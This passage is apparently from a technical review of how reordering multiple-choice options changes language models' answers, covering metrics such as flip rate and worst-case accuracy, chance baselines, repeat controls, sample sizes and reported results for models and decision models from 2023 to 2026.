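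Nowak and colleagues found that many models scored highest on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, when the options were in their published order. Even small changes in the position of the correct answer caused large drops in scores. They attribute this to the models' reliance on position. Memorisation would produce the same pattern, and so might the worked examples, whose correct answers were also moved to a single position in the runs that didn't use the published order.

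Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, though. Khan and Logesh used new questions written by a language model, so Laya could not have learned their published order, and a quarter of its answers still flipped. Zheng and colleagues found that randomly shuffling the options of benchmark questions left the models' letter preferences about the same. If those preferences came from memorising the right letter for each question, shuffling should have changed them.

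Contamination can also make answers more stable. A model that has memorised the letter C will flip when the options move, but one that has memorised the word "heat" will choose it in every order. A low flip rate on an old benchmark could therefore partly reflect memorisation, and the same model might flip more often on new questions.

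## Measuring order sensitivity and comparing it with chance

How stable a model looks depends on how the tester counts. Suppose a model answers four questions, each with the options w, x, y and z. It answers each question five times, with the options in each of the four cyclic orders and once in reverse. The table shows the content it chose each time. Each column heading lists the options in order, starting with the one labelled A.

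| Question | Correct | wxyz | zwxy | yzwx | xyzw | zyxw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w | w | w | w | w | w |
| 2 | x | y | y | y | y | y |
| 3 | w | w | z | y | x | z |
| 4 | x | w | x | x | x | w |

In every order, the model picks the correct option on question 1 and the same wrong option on question 2. On question 3 it always answers A, whichever option is listed there. On question 4 it picks the correct option in most orders, but not in the published order or its reverse.

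Let zⱼ be the content chosen under the j-th of m orders and c the correct content. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. All the measures except the last are averages over questions, and all except the first use the four cyclic orders.

| Measure | Formula for one question | Example | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation rate | 1[z(published) ≠ z(reversed)] | 25% | no |
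| Flip rate | 1 − Πⱼ 1[zⱼ = z₁] | 50% | no |
| Pairwise flip rate | pairs that differ ÷ m(m − 1)/2 | 37.5% | no |
| Consistency rate | 1 − pairwise flip rate | 62.5% | no |
| Share of the most frequent answer | count of the most frequent answer ÷ m | 75% | no |
| Average accuracy | (1/m) Σⱼ 1[zⱼ = c] | 50% | yes |
| Worst-case accuracy | Πⱼ 1[zⱼ = c] | 25% | yes |
| Best-case accuracy | 1 − Πⱼ 1[zⱼ ≠ c] | 75% | yes |
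| Sensitivity gap | best-case − worst-case accuracy | 50 points | yes |
| RStd | √((1/K) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)²), over letters i | 17.7 points | yes |

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, introduced the fluctuation rate for two orders, forward and backward. Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025), in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, extended it to any number of orders by counting a question if at least one answer differs from the first. The extended version is the same measure as the flip rate.

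Goliakova and colleagues also proposed worst-case accuracy, because an average accuracy of 50% could mean that the model always gets the same half of the questions right or that it gets every question right half the time. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) divide worst-case accuracy by average accuracy and call the result accuracy retention, which is 50% in the example.

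Comparing accuracy between orders can miss order sensitivity. The model in the example gets two of the four questions right in every cyclic order, so its accuracy stays the same even though half of its answers flip. The sensitivity gap can miss this too, depending on how it is calculated. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka described the gap only in words, as the difference between a model's maximum and minimum performance. If that means the best and worst single order, the gap here is zero. The formula in the table, from Goliakova and colleagues, picks the best and worst order separately for each question and gives a gap of 50 points.

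### Accuracy by letter

RStd, the standard deviation of recalls, comes from Zheng and colleagues, who preferred it to counting how often a model picks each letter because even a perfect model would pick C often if C were often the correct answer. In the formula, rᵢ is the model's accuracy on questions whose correct option is at letter i, and r̄ is the mean of these accuracies over the letters. In the example, accuracy is 75% when the correct option is at A, 25% at B, and 50% at C and D.

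Those four figures all cover the same questions, because the cyclic orders put each correct option at every letter once. With a single order, each letter has its own set of questions, so RStd also reflects differences in difficulty between the sets. Hanna and Feng got single-order RStds of 2.3 to 3.6 points on MMLU with their method, which scores one option at a time and never shows the model a list.

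Relational options explain part of that, and chance explains some of the rest. If 1,140 questions are spread evenly over four letters, each letter has 285. For a model with 82% accuracy, the standard error of each letter's accuracy is about 2.3 points, so an RStd of around 2 is normal without a position effect.

*Look at the Text* (2024) adds a measure that needs no labels, the entropy of the answers to one question over several shuffles:

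H = −Σ P(answer) log₂ P(answer).

It is zero for questions 1 and 2, 0.81 bits for question 4, and 2 bits for question 3, where all four answers differ.

### One name, several quantities

Papers use "flip rate" for at least four different things:

- Hanna and Feng and Ok and colleagues count questions whose answer changes under any cyclic order.
- Huang and colleagues count questions whose answer changes between the original order and one shuffled order.
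- Liu and colleagues count pairs of orders, as do Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, who call the question-level measure "any flip".
- *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) counts questions that a model gets right under some orders and wrong under others.

The choice of measure makes a large difference. For the small model Qwen3-0.6B, Khan and colleagues found a pairwise flip rate of 42%, but the model changed its answer to 77% of the questions under at least one of eight orders. The definition in *Rigel-Ladon* requires an answer key and misses switches from one wrong option to another. Such switches made up 34% of the pairs that differed for Qwen3-0.6B.

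"Consistency" is ambiguous too. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) defines it as the share of answer pairs that agree. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines it, for four-option questions, as the share of answers that match the most frequent one. The model in the example would score 62.5% by the first definition and 75% by the second. The second paper's "consistent accuracy" counts a four-option question as correct if the most frequent answer is right. Question 4 would count as correct on that measure but not on worst-case accuracy.

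### Which orders to try

Four options have 4! = 24 possible orders, and ten options have 3,628,800, so testers usually try only a few. Goliakova and colleagues ran ten models with fewer than ten billion parameters on 17 tasks under every possible order. They then checked how well the flip rate from a smaller set of orders predicted the flip rate from all of them, using R², the share of the variation in the full flip rate that the smaller set accounts for.

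| Set of orders | Number of orders | Balanced for K > 2? | R² with the full flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random orders | 2 | no | 0.48 |
| Published and reversed | 2 | no | 0.83 |
| K random orders | K | rarely | 0.94 |
| Cyclic | K | yes | 0.95 |
| All | K! | yes | 1 |

A set of orders is balanced if each option appears in each position equally often. With four options, the published order and its reverse are not balanced, because the option at B only moves to C. Cyclic orders are balanced but keep most neighbours together, with option w directly before option x in three of the four. For this reason, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues trained on the four cyclic orders plus the reverse, which breaks up the neighbours but gives up exact balance.

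Several measures that Goliakova and colleagues tested predicted the full flip rate well. Worst-case accuracy over the cyclic orders had an R² of 0.92, and it was the best predictor of the full flip rate and published-order accuracy together. But average accuracy, which doesn't measure whether individual answers change, still reached 0.88. A high R² here may therefore show little more than that accurate models flip less.

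Adding orders cannot lower the flip rate, since a question that flips under one set of orders also flips under any larger set that includes it. Ok and colleagues measured how much the cyclic orders miss, using eight models on four benchmarks. The mean flip rate was 0.357 under four random orders, 0.377 under the four cyclic orders and 0.472 under all 24. Yet the combinations of model and benchmark ranked almost identically whether the flip rate came from the cyclic orders or all 24, with a rank correlation of 0.997.

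Cyclic orders are therefore good enough for comparing models, but they can't show that a particular answer is stable. On average, about one in ten answers that stayed the same under the cyclic orders changed under another balanced set of four orders.

Testing only two orders misses many more flips. Khan and Logesh examined questions on which the decision model Laya was known to flip. Two random orders exposed 77% of them when there were three options, 56% with five and 48% with twelve. Four orders exposed 92% with five options and 82% with twelve. The figures for twelve options are probably too high, because the researchers had tried only six orders to find the flipping questions.

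Worst-case accuracy can fall but not rise as the tester adds orders. Liu and colleagues, who use K balanced orders per question, point out that their worst-case estimates are therefore too high. The pairwise flip rate is an average over pairs, so it can be higher or lower with fewer orders. This makes it better for comparing studies that used different numbers of orders.

### What chance alone produces

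A model that guesses uniformly among K options gives the same answer twice with probability 1/K, so its pairwise flip rate is

1 − 1/K,

or 75% with four options. Its answers to one question agree under all m orders with probability K × (1/K)ᵐ, so its flip rate is

1 − K^(1 − m).

If a model guesses independently and uniformly among four options, its answer will change at least once across four orders on 98.4% of questions (1 − 1/64). With two orders, the figure is 75%. A flip rate of 70% would therefore be close to chance in a two-order test but far below it in a four-order test.

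Guessing doesn't set an upper limit, because a model that always answers A can flip even more:

| Behaviour, four options | Pairwise flip rate, cyclic orders | Pairwise flip rate, all 24 orders | Flip rate, cyclic orders | Share of the most frequent answer, cyclic orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses uniformly | 75% | 75% | 98.4% | 53% |
| Always answers A | 100% | 78% | 100% | 25% |
| Always chooses the same content | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

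In the cyclic orders, the model that always answers A never picks the same option twice, like Phi-3-mini on the radiator question. Among all 24 orders, each order can be paired with 23 others, five of which have the same option at A. The pairwise flip rate is therefore 18/23, or 78%, which is hard to tell from guessing.

Random guessing among four options produces a most frequent answer whose share is well above 25%. Over four tries, the share averages 53%, because some option usually comes up at least twice. Over 24 orders, the average would drop to a little over a third.

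Khan and colleagues found a case in which guessing and always answering A give the same flip rate. They reduced the precision of Qwen3-0.6B's weights to three bits, and its accuracy fell to 25.4%. Its pairwise flip rate was 75.0%, exactly what guessing would produce, but the model answered A 87% of the time. Each pair combined one cyclic order with one cyclic shift of the reversed order. The same option appears at A in a quarter of such pairs, so always answering A also gives a 75% flip rate.

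### Matching the baseline to the model's accuracy

Few models guess on every question, so a fairer comparison takes accuracy into account. Suppose a model is right with probability a under each order, independently of the other orders, and spreads its errors evenly over the K − 1 wrong options. Two of its answers agree in two cases:

- Both are right, with probability a².
- Both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option, with probability (1 − a)²/(K − 1).

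The pairwise flip rate is whatever remains:

1 − a² − (1 − a)²/(K − 1).

This reduces to 1 − 1/K, the rate for guessing, when a = 1/K. With four options, it is 59% at 60% accuracy, 35% at 80% and 19% at 90%. For a very accurate model, it is about twice the error rate, because either of the two answers could be wrong.

Real models usually have pairwise flip rates well below this baseline. Khan and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B, run at full precision, had an accuracy of 49.4% and a flip rate of 42%, compared with 67% from the formula. The larger Qwen3-1.7B had an accuracy of 67.4% and a flip rate of 28%, compared with 51% from the formula.

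That doesn't make these models robust. The formula assumes that every question is equally hard and that a mistake under one order has no connection with a mistake under another. Consider three models, each with 80% accuracy on four-option questions:

- The first makes independent errors on every question. Its pairwise flip rate is 35%.
- The second knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses the rest. Its pairwise flip rate is 0.267 × 0.75, or 20%.
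- The third knows 80% of the answers and repeats the same mistake on each of the others. Its pairwise flip rate is zero.

A rate below the independence baseline is therefore normal and may only mean that the model repeats its mistakes. A rate above the baseline is more informative because it suggests that something, such as a letter preference, makes the answers differ more often than they would if they were independent.

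*Accuracy-matched baselines* are useful for judging a modification to a model. Rounding the weights to fewer bits saves memory but makes the model less accurate, and a less accurate model tends to flip more. Khan and colleagues wanted to know whether rounding causes more flips than the loss of accuracy explains. They imagined taking the original model's answers and replacing each one with a random option with probability r, chosen so that accuracy drops by the right amount:

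r = (original accuracy − new accuracy) / (original accuracy − 0.25).

Both answers in a pair survive with probability (1 − r)², and such a pair differs at the original rate F₀. If at least one answer is random, the pair differs with probability 0.75. The baseline is therefore

(1 − r)² F₀ + 0.75 (1 − (1 − r)²).

Four-bit weights lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 49.4% to 35.1%, so r is 0.59 and the baseline is 69%. The measured flip rate was 64%. The researchers found no flips beyond those that lower accuracy would produce, but they call this weak evidence. Real errors tend to repeat across orders, which makes the baseline too high and could hide extra flips.

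Their result for letters was clearer. They measured how far the model's choice of letters departed from an even spread, on a scale where 0 is perfectly even. After rounding, the model strongly favoured one letter, and the figure rose from 0.15 to 0.53. Replacing answers at random should have lowered it to 0.06. One draw of random noise of the same strength as the rounding left the figure at 0.15 and another raised it to 0.37, so the researchers couldn't say whether rounding itself caused the rise.

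### Letter imbalance equals flip rate times skew

The flip rate alone can't separate guessing from always answering A, since both are close to 100%. Ok and colleagues proved an identity that separates them without labels. It starts from the *pooled letter imbalance*, which is the standard deviation, across letters, of each letter's share of all the answers. For any balanced set of orders,

pooled letter imbalance = flip rate × positional skew,

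where the *positional skew* is the same standard deviation computed only from the questions that flip.

To prove this, let F be the flip rate, f(i) the share of all answers that fall on letter i, and g(i) the same share among questions whose answers flip.

1. A question that doesn't flip has the same chosen content under every order. In a balanced set, that content stands at each letter equally often, so the question contributes a share of exactly 1/K to every letter.
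2. Such questions make up 1 − F of the total, and flipping questions make up F. Hence f(i) = (1 − F)/K + F g(i).
3. Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives f(i) − 1/K = F (g(i) − 1/K).
4. Every letter's departure from an even share is therefore F times its departure among the flipping questions, so the standard deviations have the same ratio.

In the four-question example, the 16 answers under cyclic orders fall on A eight times, on B twice, and on C and D three times each. The standard deviation of these shares is 0.147. For the two questions that flip, the answers fall on A six times, never on B, and on C and D once each, so the skew is 0.293. Multiplying this by the flip rate of 0.5 gives 0.147 again.

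The model that always answers A has a skew of 0.433, the largest possible value with four options. The skew of a model that guesses uniformly at random approaches zero as the number of questions grows.

The identity shows why a single bias score can mislead, though it is only arithmetic and doesn't explain why a model flips. Many flips with a mild lean produce the same score as a few flips with a strong one. Ok and colleagues compared base models with versions of the same models that had received further training. The pooled imbalance and the flip rate moved in opposite directions in 30% of all comparisons, and in 16% of those where both changes were statistically clear.

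When the tester uses balanced orders, RStd similarly equals the flip rate times the standard deviation, across letters, of accuracy on the questions that flip. This explains an odd result of Hanna and Feng. When they told Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, its RStd on MMLU fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points, but its flip rate fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%. The model changed its answers about as often as before, but its accuracy no longer depended much on which letter held the correct option.

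The balance condition matters because, with four random orders per question, a stable answer can appear at A more often than at D and create an imbalance by itself. Ok and colleagues found that the identity was then typically off by about a sixth. A tester can correct for this without labels by subtracting the stable questions' contribution.

### The repeat control

All these measures also count changes that come from random sampling. Nalbandyan and colleagues asked models each question five times at a temperature of 0.7. On MMLU-Pro, even the most consistent Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, gave the same answer in only 83.3% of pairs of runs. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always solve the problem. Hanna and Feng note that answers from models that run on a provider's servers may still vary.

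The repeat control has to use as many calls as the order test. Suppose a model answers a question with "heat" 90% of the time and "light" 10% of the time, whatever the order. Two calls give different answers with probability 18%, but four calls include both answers with probability 34%. A tester who compared the flip rate over four orders with the flip rate over two identical calls would see an order effect where none exists.

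Ok and colleagues avoided this trap with three closed models on 535 MMLU questions. They compared two calls in the same order with two calls in different orders:

| Model | Flip rate, four orders | Two calls, same order | Two calls, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

GPT-6 Luna was the only model whose answers changed detectably more often when the options were reordered than when the same question was repeated. From the flip rates in the first column alone, all three models would have appeared sensitive to order.

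The comparison also has an exact interpretation. Let p and q be the lists of answer probabilities under two orders. Two calls in the first order differ with probability 1 − Σp², two calls in the second with probability 1 − Σq², and one call in each with probability 1 − Σpq. Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

½ Σ (p − q)².

This excess is zero only if the two orders give identical probabilities. It can't be negative, although an estimate of it can be. Estimating it requires repeats in both orders. It also picks up changes too small to alter the most probable answer. If heat has a probability of 90% in one order and 60% in the other, with light taking the rest, the excess is 9 percentage points, even though heat is the most probable answer in both orders.

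If a model returns probabilities, testers can compare them directly. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) measured the total variation between two replies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. On three datasets, reordering the options moved the probabilities of the decision model Jev by 0.168, 0.062 and 0.069 on average. Repeating the identical request moved them by 0.042, 0.017 and 0.016, about a quarter as much. The test used only 30 questions per dataset.

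Without a repeat control, the cause of the changes is easy to misread. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* reports that small models lost about as many correct answers through shuffling as they gained, and concludes that the changes were random and unrelated to position. However, a model that always answered A would also lose about as many as it gained, because shuffling moves the correct option to A about as often as away from it. The paper also found no significant unevenness in the letters chosen, which is evidence against a letter preference. Asking the questions again in the same order would have directly tested whether the changes were random.

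### How many questions a test needs

With N independently chosen questions, the 95% margin of error of a flip rate F is about

1.96 √(F(1 − F)/N).

Hanna and Feng used 1,140 MMLU questions. Their intervals were 10.7% to 14.6% for a flip rate of 12.6%, and 46.4% to 52.3% for a flip rate of 49.4%, as the formula predicts. Measuring a flip rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 questions. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model with a flip rate of 2% and one with 4% requires about 1,100 questions per model. The official LSAT in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* had 77 questions. Even if no answers had flipped, the true flip rate could have been almost 4%.

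Testing more orders of the same questions can't replace testing more questions, because comparisons that share a question tend to go the same way. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* made 120 comparisons per dataset, using 30 questions in four reorderings each. To get an accurate margin of error, the tester should resample whole questions, keeping all the answers to each one together.

Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, considers how to divide a fixed number of calls between questions and repeats. For yes-or-no questions, he estimates how often a model departs from its own most probable answer. With m questions and n calls for each, the mean squared error is at most

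1/(8m) + 1/(πn) + 1/(2mn).

With a budget of B calls, this bound is smallest when m and n are both close to √B. For 10,000 calls, that means about 63 questions with 160 calls each.

That advice doesn't apply to the pairwise rates. Nowak's estimate needs many repeats because it is too low with only a few. If a model answers yes half the time, the true value is 50%, but two calls give an average estimate of 25%. The share of pairs that differ doesn't have this bias, and two calls give 50% on average. Testers who measure pairwise disagreement should therefore use most of their calls to test more questions. The flip rate and worst-case accuracy do need several orders per question, because they depend on finding an order that changes the answer.

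Measuring positional skew requires the most questions, because only questions whose answers flip contribute to it. With a strong model that has a flip rate of 2%, about 23 of 1,140 questions would be usable.

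## How much option order matters across models, 2023 to 2026

Order sensitivity appeared enormous in the first measurements. In 2023, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, on five sets of questions. They used the correct answers to look for one order of each question's options that made the model right and another that made it wrong, which they called an oracle ordering.

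| Question set | Options | GPT-4, published order | GPT-4, worst to best | InstructGPT, published order | InstructGPT, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 3 | 92.3% | 84.2–97.3% | 64.0% | 24.6–98.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 84.3% | 71.7–94.6% | 72.3% | 48.3–91.4% |
| High-school chemistry | 4 | 71.9% | 48.3–90.1% | 44.8% | 16.3–82.8% |
| Professional law | 4 | 66.1% | 53.4–78.2% | 48.6% | 23.7–74.3% |
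| Abstract algebra | 4 | 57.0% | 27.0–80.0% | 33.0% | 2.0–72.0% |

The gap between GPT-4's algebra scores of 27% and 80% is the share of questions, 53%, that it got right in some orders and wrong in others. In logical deduction, that share was 13%. An ordinary shuffle of the options would not move the algebra score from 27% to 80%, because the best order differs from question to question.

The researchers also found that InstructGPT was sensitive to option order on more than 60% of the questions where GPT-4 was. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about that size, because InstructGPT was sensitive on 43 to 74% of all questions. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that certain questions cause the sensitivity.

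In 2024, Gupta and colleagues gave ten open models MMLU with the answer options in their published order and in two random shuffles. They then counted the questions that a model got right both before and after a shuffle. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 80.3% in the published order and 75.3% by this stricter count, a relative loss of 6.2%. Falcon-40B-Instruct fell from 54.7% to 39.8%, a relative loss of 27.2%.

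This score can only go down, because it removes questions that a model gets wrong after the options are shuffled but doesn't add those it newly gets right. If a model's successes in the two orders were independent, its relative loss would equal its error rate, which is about 20% for the Llama model and 45% for Falcon. Both lost much less than that.

Newer models lost less than some larger ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 12.7%, compared with 14.8% for the older Llama-2-70B. Losses were larger in problem-solving subjects such as high-school mathematics, where they ranged from 10.5% to 42.9%. Part of this may be because options in mathematics are often numbers, and reordering them breaks their numerical order.

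In March 2025, Nalbandyan and colleagues reported in *SCORE* that reordering the options changed accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 4 to 13.5 points, depending on the model. Gains and losses partly cancel in a benchmark score, so the share of answers that changed must have been at least as large.

### Frontier models in 2026

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, from April 2026, reports very different results. Eight models that reason before answering took 1,037 law-school admission questions, once with the five options in their published order and once with them shuffled.

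| Model | Accuracy, published order | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Share of questions | Same answer in five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 3 | 2 | 0.5% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 4 | 3 | 0.7% | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 5 | 6 | 1.1% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 14 | 11 | 2.4% | 94.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 17 | 15 | 3.1% | 92.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 32 | 32 | 6.2% | 88.9% |
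| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 130 | 129 | 25.0% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 150 | 158 | 29.7% | 35.3% |

These counts leave out switches from one wrong option to another. This hardly matters for GPT-5, which got about ten questions wrong both times and so changed at most 1.4% of its answers. The 7-billion-parameter model got about 290 wrong both times, so it could have changed anywhere from 30% to 58% of its answers.

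The models may have seen these questions in training, which could have made their answers more stable, but the result was similar on a test of 77 questions released after their training data ended. Each of the six larger models had one to four changes of this kind, while the two small ones had 21 and 29.

Two months later, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, reported considerably higher figures for newer models. Their audit, Facet-Probe, covers 18 multimodal models, which take images as well as text. For option order, they used questions from CommonsenseQA, MMLU-Pro and MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, and put each question to the models in six orders. The flip rates of the closed models were:

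- ChatGPT 5.5: 9%
- Gemini-Pro 3.1: 11%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 13%
- Gemini-Flash 3: 17%
- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 20%
- ChatGPT 5.4-mini: 23%

Among the twelve open models, the rate ranged from 27% for Qwen3.5-VL 27B to 79% for the 0.8B version in the same family. So a very small model from 2026 can still be about as unstable as the 2023 models.

The contrast with the LSAT results comes partly from the test design. Six orders give an answer more chances to change than one shuffle does, and Facet-Probe also counts switches between wrong options. The flip rate also depends on the questions. In a follow-up test, Gemini-Pro's was 6% on CommonsenseQA, 10% on MMLU-Pro and 29% on MathVision.

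Paruchuri and colleagues also reordered other things, including images, passages of evidence and retrieved documents. The most stable model, Gemini-Pro, had an average flip rate of 13.4% across all five kinds of reordering. In one dataset, 52 of the 70 questions referred to images by their position, so moving the images could change the correct answer. The researchers excluded those questions from their main figures.

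### Reordering compared with asking again

The last column of the LSAT table comes from a separate experiment in which each model answered every question five times, so it can serve as a repeat control. GPT-5 gave mixed answers to 7.2% of questions. When five answers are not all the same, at least four of the ten possible pairs differ, so at least 2.9% of GPT-5's pairs of repeats differed. That is more than the share of its answers that changed after the shuffle, which was at most 1.4%. The comparison is rough because GPT-5 was slightly less accurate in the repeat experiment, but it gives no sign that order had an effect of its own.

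Ok and colleagues directly compared reordering the options with repeating the same question, and found a detectable order effect in only one of three closed models, GPT-6 Luna. Even for Luna, repeating the question changed four-fifths as many answers as reordering the options. Huang and colleagues tested Luna as a decision model, and Paruchuri and colleagues ran repeat controls on two Gemini models.

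| Model | What moved | Calls compared | Changed on identical repeats | Changed on reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna as a decision model | options, five datasets | 2 | 0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | medical images | 6 | 3% | 10% |
| Gemini-Flash 3 | medical images | 6 | 10% | 14% |
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | medical evidence | 6 | 11% | 20% |
| Gemini-Flash 3 | medical evidence | 6 | 15% | 21% |

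As a decision model, Luna always gives the same reply to the same request, so every change must come from the order of the options.

Option order also affects the Gemini models' answers beyond the noise. On MMLU-Pro, Paruchuri and colleagues attribute about 51 to 75% of these models' flips under reordering to the order of the options. The rest would probably have happened without reordering, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero.

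### What an easy test can reveal

A model that answers nearly every question correctly makes very few errors that could reveal a preference for a particular letter. Tamba (2026) argues in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* that this undermines much of the evidence that option order has little effect on frontier models. He tested four models from different companies (GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) on questions from five MMLU subjects, with the options in every possible order. He published a cryptographic fingerprint of his predictions before he had seen half of the data, to show that he hadn't adjusted them to fit the results.

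Tamba could detect position bias only where a model's accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95%. Within that band, weaker models showed a steady decline from A to D, while models in a narrow range of ability showed only a drop at D. Frontier models score above the band on standard MMLU, so he concludes that finding no bias there means "not measurable, not unbiased".

Simple arithmetic supports the upper limit. The study made 24,000 calls, which works out at 50 questions per subject if Tamba divided them evenly. Each model then gave 1,200 answers per subject. At 98% accuracy, 24 of those would be wrong, and a single question that the model gets wrong in all 24 orders would account for every one of them. Such a result would say nothing about position. Ok and colleagues give a general bound. Every question that flips includes at least one wrong answer, so with K cyclic orders and average accuracy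 A,

flip rate ≤ K(1 − A).

With four options and 99% accuracy, at most 4% of questions can flip, whatever the model's preferences are.

The lower limit is less convincing as a general rule. Khan and colleagues' three-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B was no more accurate than guessing, but its preference for A was strong enough to notice without a sensitive test. The limits of the band probably depend on the number of questions and the strength of the preference. A tester with thousands of questions could look for a weak preference even in a model with more than 95% accuracy.

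"Not measurable" also applies to the model's preference more than to its effect on users. If GPT-5 changes at most 1.4% of its LSAT answers, then order makes little practical difference on questions like those. The danger lies in assuming that it will make as little difference on harder ones. Liu and colleagues tested ten decision models, and their results for four of these show how misleading an easy benchmark can be. The table gives average accuracy, followed by the pairwise flip rate:

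| Decision model | ARC-Challenge, 4 options | MMLU, 4 options | MMLU-Pro, up to 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 97.8%, 0.6% | 91.8%, 2.1% | 81.3%, 9.6% |
| Mammoth-1 27B | 97.5%, 1.1% | 89.3%, 4.6% | 77.3%, 11.4% |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 96.4%, 2.7% | 85.4%, 10.0% | 56.2%, 37.9% |
| d3-mini 4.5B | 95.5%, 1.4% | 80.5%, 5.0% | 56.5%, 16.2% |

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, option order seems to have almost no effect on any of the four. On MMLU, which has the same number of options but harder questions, their flip rates are about three to four times as high. Flip rates don't depend only on accuracy, since the OpenAI Decisions API and d3-mini are equally accurate on MMLU-Pro, but the API changes its answer more than twice as often.

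### Decision models with long lists of options

Among current systems, option order has the largest effects on decision models. Other software often acts on these models' answers without a person checking them, for example to route a customer's request or choose an agent's next tool. Huang and colleagues point out that the order of the options usually comes from a tool registry or the layout of a web page rather than from anyone's choice. Anyone who controls that order may therefore be able to steer the decision.

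Liu and colleagues tested eight open models, with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, and two closed ones. On MMLU-Pro, each model's worst-case accuracy was 13.5% to 64.2% lower than its average accuracy.

To isolate the effect of the number of options, they took 200 requests to a digital assistant from a benchmark called CLINC150 and asked the models what the user wanted. They started with four options and kept adding more until they reached all 151. The OpenAI Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy in the worst case with four options, but only 44.2% with 151. The table shows the difference between average and worst-case accuracy, in percentage points:

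| Decision model | 4 options | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 151 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Decisions API | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 19.1 | 38.2 | 47.8 |
| Kev 4B | 2.9 | 6.3 | 12.2 | 26.0 | 32.8 | 37.8 |
| Jev | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Mammoth-1 27B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Part of this growth comes from the measure, since with 151 options a model had to be right in all 151 orders. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of answering a question correctly in each order, independently of the others. It would be right in all of four orders 96% of the time, but in all of 151 orders only 22% of the time. The pairwise flip rate doesn't get stricter as the number of orders grows. With all 151 options, it was 13.5% for the OpenAI Decisions API, 5.4% for Jev and 1.1% for Mammoth. The first two rates are still substantial, but far less dramatic than the fall to 44.2%.

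Huang and colleagues compared one original order with one shuffle, however many options there were, so their measure treated all list lengths alike. They used the open model Qwen3-8B as a decision model and increased the number of options from 2 to 20. The flip rate rose from 4.7% to 17.0% on banking requests and from 5.3% to 18.7% on newsgroup posts.

To find out why, they measured how sure the model was without any influence from order. They showed it each option alone, asked whether it was right, and turned the replies into probabilities for the whole list. With 20 options, a shuffle changed more than a third of the answers where the leading option had a probability below 0.8, but only 7% where it had at least 0.999. As the list grew from 2 to 20 options, the share of questions where the leading option had at least 0.999 fell from 82% to 43%. A longer list gives the model more plausible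 alternatives, so on more questions the top options are close enough that their order can decide the answer.

The extra options aren't all equally likely to be chosen, though. In at least 90% of the flips, the answer before or after the shuffle was among the three options the model rated highest when it rated each option on its own.

### Several decisions in a row

An agent that books a flight or fills in a form makes many choices, and one changed answer is enough to change what it does. Liu and colleagues tested this with 190 web tasks from the Mind2Web benchmark, each with at least five steps and ten candidate elements per step. They counted a model as successful up to a given step only if every choice to that point was correct.

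In the worst case, Mammoth kept 88.8% of its average success rate at the first step and 53.8% by the fifth. Eight of the ten models kept less than half by then. By step ten, nine of the ten models had a better than even chance of making a different series of choices when the order changed, and the most stable model had a 46.6% chance.

Mammoth's decline is almost exactly what you would expect if the same proportional loss compounded at each step. A model that keeps 88.8% of its success at each of five steps keeps 0.888⁵, or 55%, overall, even if it doesn't become less stable as the task goes on. The test also gave each model the correct earlier actions at every step, so a wrong click never sent it to the wrong page. An agent on a live website would have to continue from its own earlier actions, so a single change near the start could affect everything after it.

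### Which conditions predict sensitivity

How hard the questions are for the particular model is the best-supported predictor of how often its answers flip. Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy. The bound above explains some of this, since it limits how often accurate models can flip. But with four options it doesn't limit flips at accuracies of 75% or less, and the correlation there was still −0.88. When they compared a model's flip rate on one benchmark with its accuracy on five others, the correlation was −0.89. Paruchuri and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 for their 18 multimodal models, though they estimated ability from the same answers they used to measure flips.

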